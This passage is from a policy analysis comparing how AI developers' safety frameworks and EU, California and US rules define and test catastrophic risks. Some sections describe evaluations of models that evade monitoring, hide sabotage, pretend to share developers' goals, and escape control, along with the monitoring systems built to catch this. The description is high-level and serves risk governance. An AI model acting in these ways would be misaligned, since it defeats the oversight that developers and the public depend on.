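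In May 2026, OpenAI partly reassembled the old category in a document for regulators, calling it "loss of control". Its three tiers combine autonomy, self-improvement and deception. A Tier 2 model can do sustained work at the level of a human expert and reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its reasoning. A Tier 3 model exceeds the best experts at most complex projects, and one example is acquiring resources despite active countermeasures. So evidence that a model can evade monitoring could count towards a tier in the regulatory document, but the *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for it.

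### Google's change from replication to stealth

Google's first framework, in May 2024, had an autonomy category with one critical level. A model would reach it if it could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had published its tests of persuasion along with tests of "self-proliferation", such as setting up a copy of a model on a new server, and tests of whether a model could reason about and modify its own setup.

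In February 2025, Google replaced autonomy with deceptive alignment, the danger that a model will pretend to share its developers' goals while working against them. The new category had two levels of "instrumental reasoning". Google DeepMind built tests of two abilities that such a model would need, and reported results for Gemini 2.5 Pro later that year:

- **Situational awareness** is the ability to discover and use relevant details about where and how the model is running.
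- **Stealth** is the ability to get around basic oversight.

These results don't continue the earlier series. The 2024 tests would flag a model that is good at renting servers, even if it left every step in a log. A model that couldn't leave Google's network but was very good at hiding sabotage within it would look dangerous on the 2025 tests.

The April 2026 framework keeps much of the wording of the first instrumental reasoning level but makes it a Tracked Capability Level, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. The change from a critical to a tracked level affects what Google promises to do:

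| | Tracked level for stealth | Critical levels for machine learning research |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| Alert threshold before the level | Not promised | Yes |
| Assessment of remaining risk | Yes, repeated periodically | Yes |
| Safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) | Not required | Required |
| Recommended security level | None specified | Level 3 or 4 |

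The tracked level still matters because it applies to high-risk uses inside Google as well as to public releases. It also makes evidence about a model's *propensities* relevant, because Google can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have those needed for serious misalignment. A model could therefore do well on the stealth tests and still be acceptable if other tests suggested that it had no propensity to use those skills.

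Google now defines the levels at which misalignment may become severe by a model's effect on machine learning research. This makes some sense, since a model that did most of Google's research would have many opportunities to influence its successors. But research ability is only a proxy for the danger, because a model that couldn't invent new training methods could still do great damage if it had access to the right systems.

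### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Google widened its biosecurity category to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in February 2025, while OpenAI narrowed its CBRN category to biological and chemical threats that April. Anthropic's current thresholds also cover only chemical and biological weapons, although its March 2025 policy still used the term CBRN.

| Framework | Earlier category | Current category | Nuclear and radiological threats |
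|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | CBRN | Biological and chemical | Research Category with no threshold |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | None | CBRN | In the category, but the upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Google | Biosecurity | CBRN | Covered by the same levels as chemical and biological threats |
| Anthropic | CBRN | Non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons | No threshold |

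#### Results before and after

Before OpenAI changed the category, it published results from multiple-choice tests of nuclear and radiological knowledge in the February 2025 card for its deep research tool. It used only unclassified information and warned that this made it difficult to reach firm conclusions about weapons. The capability findings for o3, published two months later, covered the three new Tracked Categories, so OpenAI no longer considered nuclear knowledge when deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold.

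OpenAI did keep one kind of test. It says it builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk requests about weapons, and evaluates whether the models refuse. This measures behaviour rather than capability. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous nuclear questions, the result doesn't show how much harm its answers to the other 1% could do.

Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 already described tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge when the company's framework still mentioned only biosecurity. After Google added the other weapons to the framework, it could use the results of those tests to judge whether a model had reached a threshold.

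The wider category is also less detailed. Google's 2024 framework had separate biological levels for helping amateurs and helping experts. The current one has a single critical level for all four types of weapon, which concerns people with low to medium resources. If Google reports that a model hasn't reached this level, readers can't tell whether the model was close to it for biology but far from it for nuclear weapons. The new tracked level may be more relevant to radiological attacks, because it covers harm that is significant but not severe.

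#### Do these tests need classified settings?

OpenAI argues that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A test written by people without clearance can only cover the public part. It might show that a model can answer many questions about nuclear physics, but a good textbook also contains those answers. People with clearance could write better questions, but publishing them or the model's answers might reveal classified information.

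OpenAI makes a separate argument that there are large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment. This suggests that even excellent advice from a chatbot would make less difference to a would-be nuclear attacker than to a biological one. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly argued that biological and chemical risks particularly called for drastic action because their material requirements were less demanding.

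Both arguments are quite convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for radiological ones. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it doesn't need fissile material or a secret design. OpenAI says only that its nuclear work also informs its radiological work, and that it will prioritize nuclear risks because they are probably much more severe. That is a reason to study nuclear weapons first, but it doesn't show that unclassified radiological tests are impossible.

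Anthropic takes another approach to the problem, described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the country's nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Such tests may be far better than public multiple-choice questions, but readers of the card learn less from them.

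### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page explaining the changes, so readers can compare many of them with the tests and reports from around the same time.

| Version | Main change to the categories or thresholds | Related tests and reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with placeholder tasks for autonomy | Replication tasks for Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 |
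| 2.0, October 2024 | AI research replaces replication as the autonomy threshold | Anthropic had already replaced the placeholder tasks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits AI research into two thresholds; adds a CBRN threshold for help to state programmes | Cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 discuss the lower research threshold |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier; regular Risk Reports afterwards |
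| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold | August 2026 Risk Report has a section on the updated threshold |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons | August 2026 Risk Report has a section on this too |

(Version 3.2 was about the powers of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and version 2.2 narrowed a security standard. Version 3.4, from July 2026, is the source for the current thresholds below.)

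#### From replication to AI research

Anthropic's first policy named specific tasks for autonomy as placeholders for a more general standard, which was whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In 2024 Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered a better test of this standard. It later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring it to change the text before changing the tasks, and listed this among the cases where it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements.

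Here the test changed before the framework did, which shows why it is hard to decide how specific a framework should be about tests. A company whose framework names exact tests may have to keep running a poor one or break its own rules. But if the framework names none, the company can change tests whenever it likes, and outsiders have little basis for objecting.

Anthropic has gradually moved towards the second option. Version 2.1 had one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher and another for dramatically speeding up AI progress. In the current version, Anthropic says it can't specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong overall argument instead, and concedes that they may disagree about what counts as a good one.

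The Claude cards show why this happened. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Opus 4.6 fell between the two cases where a test gives a clear answer: when every model fails it, and when every model passes it and everyone agrees that it measures the right thing.

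The current category has a broad name, "Automated R&D in key domains", and its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic will evaluate only AI research, so a result for this category provides no direct evidence about automated weapons research. Anthropic is starting with AI partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields, and partly because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other threats.

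#### Three thresholds for faster AI research

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but they don't set them at the same point.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
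| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research agent, or produce a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | Have been used to speed up AI progress substantially | Historical rates |
| Google, automation | Do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI | Roughly the same cost |
| Anthropic | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or plausibly cause the rate of AI progress to double | Up to five times the cost; the expected rate and the fastest sustained earlier rate |

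Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it may sound. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years at that rate would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means reaching 81 in one year, not 18. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's factor of five would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000, in one year. (OpenAI counts generations of models, so this only gives a sense of the difference.)

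Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it means twice the progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers. The two differ because research often has diminishing returns. If progress rose with the square root of research effort, for instance, doubling everyone's productivity would speed up progress by only 41%. A survey in which staff said AI made them twice as productive might have seemed to meet the earlier wording, but it wouldn't meet the new one.

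All three companies have stopped treating replication as a separate threshold. OpenAI made it a Research Category, Google replaced it with deceptive alignment, and none of Anthropic's four current thresholds is about it. Shanghai AI Laboratory still tests it. There is a good argument for the companies' choice, because a model that can copy itself may do little harm if it has no dangerous abilities or goals. But replication tests give a fairly clear result, since the copy either runs or doesn't. Agreeing on whether a model is "plausibly" responsible for doubling the pace of research is much harder.

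#### Misalignment gets its own category

Anthropic's previous policy required the company to make a case about misalignment if a model crossed the lower threshold for AI research ability. The case had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. By late 2025, Anthropic had become less confident that it could tell whether a model had crossed that threshold.

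When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy made Risk Reports a general requirement. The current policy has a separate category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the August *Risk Report* has a long section under almost the same name.

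The reports on sabotage came before the policy that made them routine. They began because an existing test could no longer settle the question. Separating misalignment from research ability was probably an improvement, because a model doesn't have to be a great researcher to sabotage a company that relies on it heavily.

However, the consequences of crossing a threshold have changed. GovAI notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Under the current policy, a test result can trigger an industry-wide recommendation that doesn't bind Anthropic, though the company says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

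#### Non-novel and novel weapons

A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold is close to OpenAI's High threshold. Tests of novice uplift are relevant here.

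They reveal little about the threshold for novel weapons, which concerns well-resourced teams. Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The model has to do work for which the team would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

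This replaced the March 2025 threshold, which covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes in developing weapons. The threshold now depends on which kind of expertise the model replaces rather than on who receives the help. Results under one version can't simply be carried over to the other, because a model might, for example, save a state programme a great deal of routine work without replacing its best scientist.

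The new threshold fits the danger better but is very hard to test with people. If there were 300 such specialists in the world, a group as large as the internet-only group in the novice trial by Hong and colleagues (76 people) would need about a quarter of them. Testers will probably have to rely on expert opinion and proxy tasks instead.

The companies also compare their models with different baselines. For novel weapons, Anthropic's threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. If a weapons team would succeed 10% of the time without AI, 15% with a 2023 model and 20% with a new one, the new model would double the success rate against Google's baseline but raise it by a third against Anthropic's. The same experiment could therefore support different conclusions at the two companies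 even if they agreed about the evidence.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. It does not appear to have published the revision by early December. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the revision will bring together safeguards for training and deployment, and better reflect future models and the environments they work in. It doesn't mention adding, removing or renaming any category.

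Constantin reported that most of the existing framework dates from December 2023. That is misleading about the categories, since OpenAI replaced two of the original four and narrowed a third in April 2025. The framework's focus on deployment decisions predates those changes, and it is the part the break-in most clearly called into question. The model responsible was still unreleased, so a test just before release would have come too late.

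The delay also matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In September, OpenAI found that Astra had reached Critical under the existing thresholds. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and described the safeguards for Critical models in the September announcement instead of in a new framework.

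Later statements suggest what the rewrite may include. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) should continue without structured safety documents. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: containing models during research, testing their alignment during internal use, and preventing misuse after release.

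OpenAI changed what it measures without waiting for the new text. It used to monitor mainly internal use of frontier models and the training runs it considered riskiest. Since August, it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

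OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

Much of this monitoring looks for what the 2025 framework calls "undermining safeguards", which is still only a Research Category. An incident and doubts about a cybersecurity threshold led to the change, which OpenAI made without making misalignment a Tracked Category.

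## Lists written into law in Europe and California

OpenAI could strengthen its monitoring in August 2026 before rewriting its framework, because it controls both. A developer has less freedom when the law sets the list of harms. The EU AI Act uses two lists. The first sorts uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit, by risk. The second covers the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Discrimination is central to the first list, but the second list's drafters removed it from the mandatory part in March 2025.

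California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, has a much narrower list than either of these.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It allows "high-risk" uses if the provider meets certain requirements. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are on a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education and border control. The Act also has transparency rules. For example, chatbot providers have to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and companies that offer image generators have to mark the output as artificial.

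The Act requires the most testing for high-risk systems. Their providers have to manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, test accuracy and robustness, and write technical documentation so that authorities can check the results. But the Act doesn't set passing scores. Technical standards should eventually supply much of the detail, but they are late.

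That delay was a major reason the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus. The European Commission proposed it in 2025, and Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026. The amendments are now in force, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in July.

| Rules | What a provider has to test or document | Start date |
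|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | No set tests, since the practice is illegal | 2 February 2025 |
| New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Safeguards that demonstrably work, for systems not intended to make such material | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | Disclosure to users; marking of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 (for marking, 2 December 2026 if the system was already on the market) |
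| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Risk management, bias, accuracy, robustness, technical documentation | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, risk assessment, incident reports | 2 August 2025 (fines possible a year later) |

The rules for hiring tools will therefore start 16 months later than planned, and some tools may never have to meet them. For example, the high-risk requirements won't apply to a hiring tool put on the market in November 2027 unless its design later changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

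The duties for general-purpose models are broader. Developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that these duties apply to a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its articles define systemic risk only in general terms, and the Code of Practice lists the individual risks.

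### The prohibition added in 2026

The omnibus added two prohibitions. One covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the new rules if it sells a system intended for this purpose. It can also break them with an ordinary image generator if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text describes adequate safeguards as ones that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the harm, even when users try fairly simple workarounds.

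A developer probably couldn't demonstrate this without testing how often its filters fail, including when users try to evade them. But the regulation names no benchmark and no acceptable failure rate, so two companies with very different results could both claim to comply.

Testing for child sexual abuse material also creates a legal problem, because a successful attack on the safeguards produces illegal material. The omnibus exempts cases where national law provides a defence, and its introductory text gives compliance testing as an example. Whether a test is legal therefore still depends on the country.

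The prohibitions apply only from 2 December 2026, so it is too early to look for their influence in system cards. But they show that lawmakers can prioritize a harm that is not specific to frontier models. The drafts and final version of the Code listed intimate deepfakes as only one of many additional risks for developers to consider. Lawmakers banned them because the apps that make them were already in wide use.

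### How the systemic risk list shrank

Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission over about nine months, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the dates of the three drafts.

| Version | Mandatory risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Drafters suggested there might be others, such as risks to public health |
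| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Developers had to consider privacy, illegal content, infrastructure failures and others |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; loss of control | Discrimination and privacy moved to an optional list |
| Final version, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Developers have to consider a long list of examples, including discrimination and privacy |

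The six risks in the first draft come from DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. Signatories would have had to base their risk assessments on that list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) then merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, as an example of that risk. Discrimination kept its own entry, but the entry now covered only illegal discrimination that resulted from a model's own tendencies, such as bias in automated decisions about large numbers of people. It excluded deliberate use of a model to discriminate.

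Signatories had to define tiers for every systemic risk they identified, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable. Under this entry, a developer would have had to decide how much illegal discrimination was too much, and then assess whether its model had reached that point. The third draft removed this requirement for discrimination unless the developer selected it as a risk.

The EU's drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory risks for legal reasons, and measurability doesn't explain the removal very well. For the second version, their criteria for choosing mandatory risks included whether developers could assess a risk and whether existing work showed how. They put discrimination on the list, and researchers already had many benchmarks for it. Loss of control stayed on the list throughout, even though it is much harder to test. At OpenAI, by contrast, a harm can fail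 to become a Tracked Category because nobody knows how to measure it.

### What developers still have to do about discrimination

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to consider discrimination but not necessarily to test for it. The process works like this:

1. The developer lists risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power.
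2. It analyses the nature and sources of each one. A systemic risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.
3. The developer identifies which risks on its list are systemic. It adds the four specified risks whatever the result.
4. It carries out evaluations, estimates probability and severity, and sets acceptance criteria for every risk it has identified.

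Suppose a developer lists discrimination, observes that older and weaker models are also biased, and concludes that the problem isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer then removes discrimination from its list at the third step, and the Code doesn't require an evaluation of it. The developer's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, must still describe how it identified risks. An official could therefore see that the developer had considered discrimination, but might have no score for it.

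Discrimination could return to a developer's assessments in two ways. If a model contributes to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, the developer may have to report this as a serious incident within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. It must then consider such incidents when it next identifies risks. The Code also lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk, so a developer might test for it while investigating another danger.

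The omnibus allows developers of general-purpose models to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. The same article explicitly does not require developers to look for bias.

### The dispute over removing it

The drafters said discrimination and privacy would be better handled by other laws, including the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems and the EU's data protection law. The Act also supports their reading by defining a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and wanted the Commission to enforce them only for risks specific to frontier models.

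The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know every use its customers will find for it, while a company that builds a hiring tool can test it on realistic job applications.

Meta refused to sign even the shorter Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Hugging Face objected to the Code's choice of risks in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, as it had since the first draft. It wanted the Code to focus on more immediate problems and welcomed regular updates, which would reduce the need to predict the state of AI years in advance.

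Civil society groups made the most detailed case against the change. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act includes effects on fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and mentions harmful bias in its introductory text. It also argued that a model's reach should matter as well as its novel abilities, because one biased model can affect many products.

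CDT then went through the laws that were supposed to fill the gap:

- **High-risk rules** apply to AI systems rather than models. The provider of a hiring tool only has to address risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information, which may not be possible if the bias comes from someone else's model.
- **Fundamental rights assessments** are a duty for public authorities and some private organisations, but most companies are exempt.
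- **The Digital Services Act** requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Data protection law covers more companies, but CDT observed that regulators were still working out how it applies to AI models.

In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), several groups warned that developers could also refuse to give customers information about risks the developers hadn't selected. Customers would need that information to do the testing the drafters expected of them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, likewise objected that assessing discrimination had become optional.

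The drafters seem to have the better argument about the definition, because a risk that is common in weak models is hard to call specific to the strongest ones. CDT's best reply is research finding that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even as they understood the dialect better. This shows that one kind of bias can grow with capability, but not that bias in general is specific to frontier models.

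But CDT has the better argument about the gap, and the omnibus has strengthened it. In 2025 the drafters could expect the rules for high-risk uses to start in August 2026. The omnibus delayed them until December 2027, so for now neither list in the AI Act requires developers to test a hiring tool, or the model behind it, for discrimination.

### Catastrophic risk in California

California's law took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk.

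The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
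- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A harm therefore has to be large enough and happen in one of the ways the law lists. The law excludes some information that people could easily find elsewhere, so a model that repeats a public textbook wouldn't normally create a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

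These hypothetical cases show how differently the laws treat the same event:

| Event | AI Act: uses | Code: systemic risks | California: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills 200 people | Not named | Specified | Yes |
| Criminals direct a model through a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage | Not named | Specified | Probably not, because humans are in control |
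| A chatbot built to sway voters manipulates millions of them | High-risk | Specified | No |
| A widely used hiring tool rejects qualified older applicants | High-risk | Developer has to consider it | No |
| An app makes sexual deepfakes of real people | Prohibited | Developer has to consider it | No |

The second row is perhaps the most surprising. The EU Code covers a model that significantly lowers the barriers to a large cyberattack, even if a human directs every step, while California's definition requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful oversight. A developer that tested only how much a model helps human hackers would have good evidence for the EU but would still need to test the model's autonomy for California.

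The phrase "single incident" also excludes many large harms that accumulate. If AI-assisted fraudsters took $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, but if each fraud counts as a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. The same applies to a chatbot that contributes to many suicides in separate conversations.

A narrow definition makes it clearer what a company has to assess, and these harms would be very hard to undo. But this law gives the company no reason to test for discrimination, privacy violations or emotional dependence.

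### Did the companies' tests change?

New headings in a company's framework are weak evidence that it has started new tests, because headings are easy to copy. In August 2025, METR published its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a free template with sample wording and placeholders that draws mainly on the EU Code. A company could complete much of it by describing tests it had already run.

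Google's framework looks more like the Code than it used to. The April 2026 version closely matches the Code's process of identifying risks, assessing them, mitigating them and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also uses some of the Code's unusual terms, such as "model-independent information" and "post-market monitoring", though the terms alone don't show that Google measures anything new.

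The manipulation category is stronger evidence. Google left manipulation out of its February 2025 framework, although two drafts of the Code had already listed it, and added it two months after the final Code. The Code may explain when Google added it, but Google's persuasion research is older than any of the drafts.

Google hasn't made discrimination a category in this framework. A model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for development and release, however biased it is. Google may still detect the bias through its other safety work.

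OpenAI also signed the Code, but its response to the manipulation entry was mostly nominal. It had removed persuasion from its framework five weeks after the third draft listed manipulation as mandatory. Its later framework for regulators lists manipulation but sets no tiers for it, though the Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail than it published.

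Anthropic also signed the Code, but its voluntary policy reflects the Code less. None of the policy's four current thresholds covers manipulation or cyber offence. Anthropic did add a category for misalignment, which overlaps with loss of control, but its trouble with the AI research threshold explains that addition better than the Code does. Anthropic keeps legal definitions in separate documents, so the law could change the company's testing without changing its main policy.

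The Code's influence is harder to detect at Microsoft, whose February 2025 framework already covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Those correspond fairly well to three of the Code's four risks, so continued testing in these areas would be little evidence of the Code's influence. Regular testing for manipulation, the fourth risk, would be more informative because Microsoft's framework didn't include it.

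Meta might seem to offer a useful comparison because it didn't sign. Its February 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. But the AI Act applies to Meta's models in the EU whether or not it signs, and California's law applies as well. If Meta added tests for loss of control, either law could be the reason. If it didn't, it might be complying in some other way. (Elon Musk's xAI is an even less useful comparison, since it signed only the safety and security chapter, the part that contains the list.)

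*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so it could lead to new tests in this area. The scores are based on what companies promised in writing, and a company might do more or less than it promises.

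California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage companies from making specific promises. A company that promises to run a named manipulation test before every release clearly breaks that promise if it skips the test, so it risks a fine much more than a company that promises to test "as appropriate".

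### The reports that go to the AI Office

The public can see only part of the evidence about the Code's effects. Before a signatory releases a model in the EU, it normally has to give the AI Office a full Model Report. The European Commission's final text requires the report to include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, an explanation of how the signatory ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory can redact only what national security law requires it to.

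Signatories only have to publish a summary of the full version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. If a model is similar to one already judged safe, they may not have to publish a summary.

A manipulation test that is missing from a company's system card may still appear in its report to the AI Office. A new section on manipulation in a public summary could also describe an old test, or a judgement the company made without a test.

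The AI Office can tell these apart much more easily. Signatories have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a replacement is about to come out, and each update has to log what changed and why. With several years of these reports, officials could check whether a company began testing for manipulation after the Code listed it, and whether anyone still measures discrimination. Outside researchers can't do the same because EU confidentiality rules protect the reports.

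## Deletions and new names in United States federal guidance

In July 2025, the White House ordered NIST to remove several subjects from a framework that organisations had already been using for two and a half years. European drafters, by contrast, removed discrimination from a mandatory list before anyone had to comply with it. The US federal government has also renamed the body that tests frontier models twice since the start of 2025, and has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in new documents. Deleting a subject could lead developers to stop testing for it, while a new name might not change what they test.

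### How NIST's framework leads to a test

NIST spent 18 months developing its AI Risk Management Framework with more than 240 organisations. The framework contains no tests of its own. Under its Measure function, an organisation is supposed to do four things:

1. Choose methods and metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and write down any risks that it will not or cannot measure.
2. Evaluate the system for each characteristic of trustworthy AI.
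3. Track the risks over time, including after release.
4. Collect feedback on whether the measurements are working.

NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be safe, fair and protective of privacy. It should be "valid and reliable", meaning that it does its job correctly and consistently. It should withstand attacks and failures, and people should be able to understand how it reaches its results. The organisation behind it should be open about the system and answerable for what the system does.

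Suppose a company tests a hiring tool for fairness and finds that it recommends 60 of 200 younger applicants (30%) and 18 of 100 older ones (18%). The older applicants' rate is 0.6 times the younger applicants' rate, and US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. NIST's framework would lead the company to calculate and record some figure of this kind, but wouldn't specify which figure to use or what value is too low.

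The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is more specific, with about 200 suggested actions for its twelve risks. Testers can look for some of the risks in a model's answers: confabulation, hateful or violent content, obscene content, harmful bias, and help with CBRN weapons. Data privacy, information security and intellectual property also depend on the training data and the system around the model. "Human–AI configuration" covers problems such as over-reliance and emotional attachment, which are hard to study without human users. Information integrity concerns the effects of convincing falsehoods becoming easy to produce. For environmental impacts and value-chain risks, which come from other companies' data and components, an organisation mostly needs good records.

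NIST suggests specific benchmarks for harmful bias, including Winogender, a set of sentences that tests whether a model links occupations with a particular gender.

### What the White House wants removed

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

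None of those three terms appears in the framework's executive summary. The closest passages concern "inequitable" outcomes for individuals and communities, and harm to the environment and the planet. The rest of the framework and the Profile have more relevant material:

| Subject to remove | Closest material | Related measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | A Govern category on the diversity of the staff who manage AI risks | None directly; a separate Measure item covers fairness and bias |
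| Climate change | A Measure item on environmental impact and sustainability | Estimates of the energy and water a model uses |
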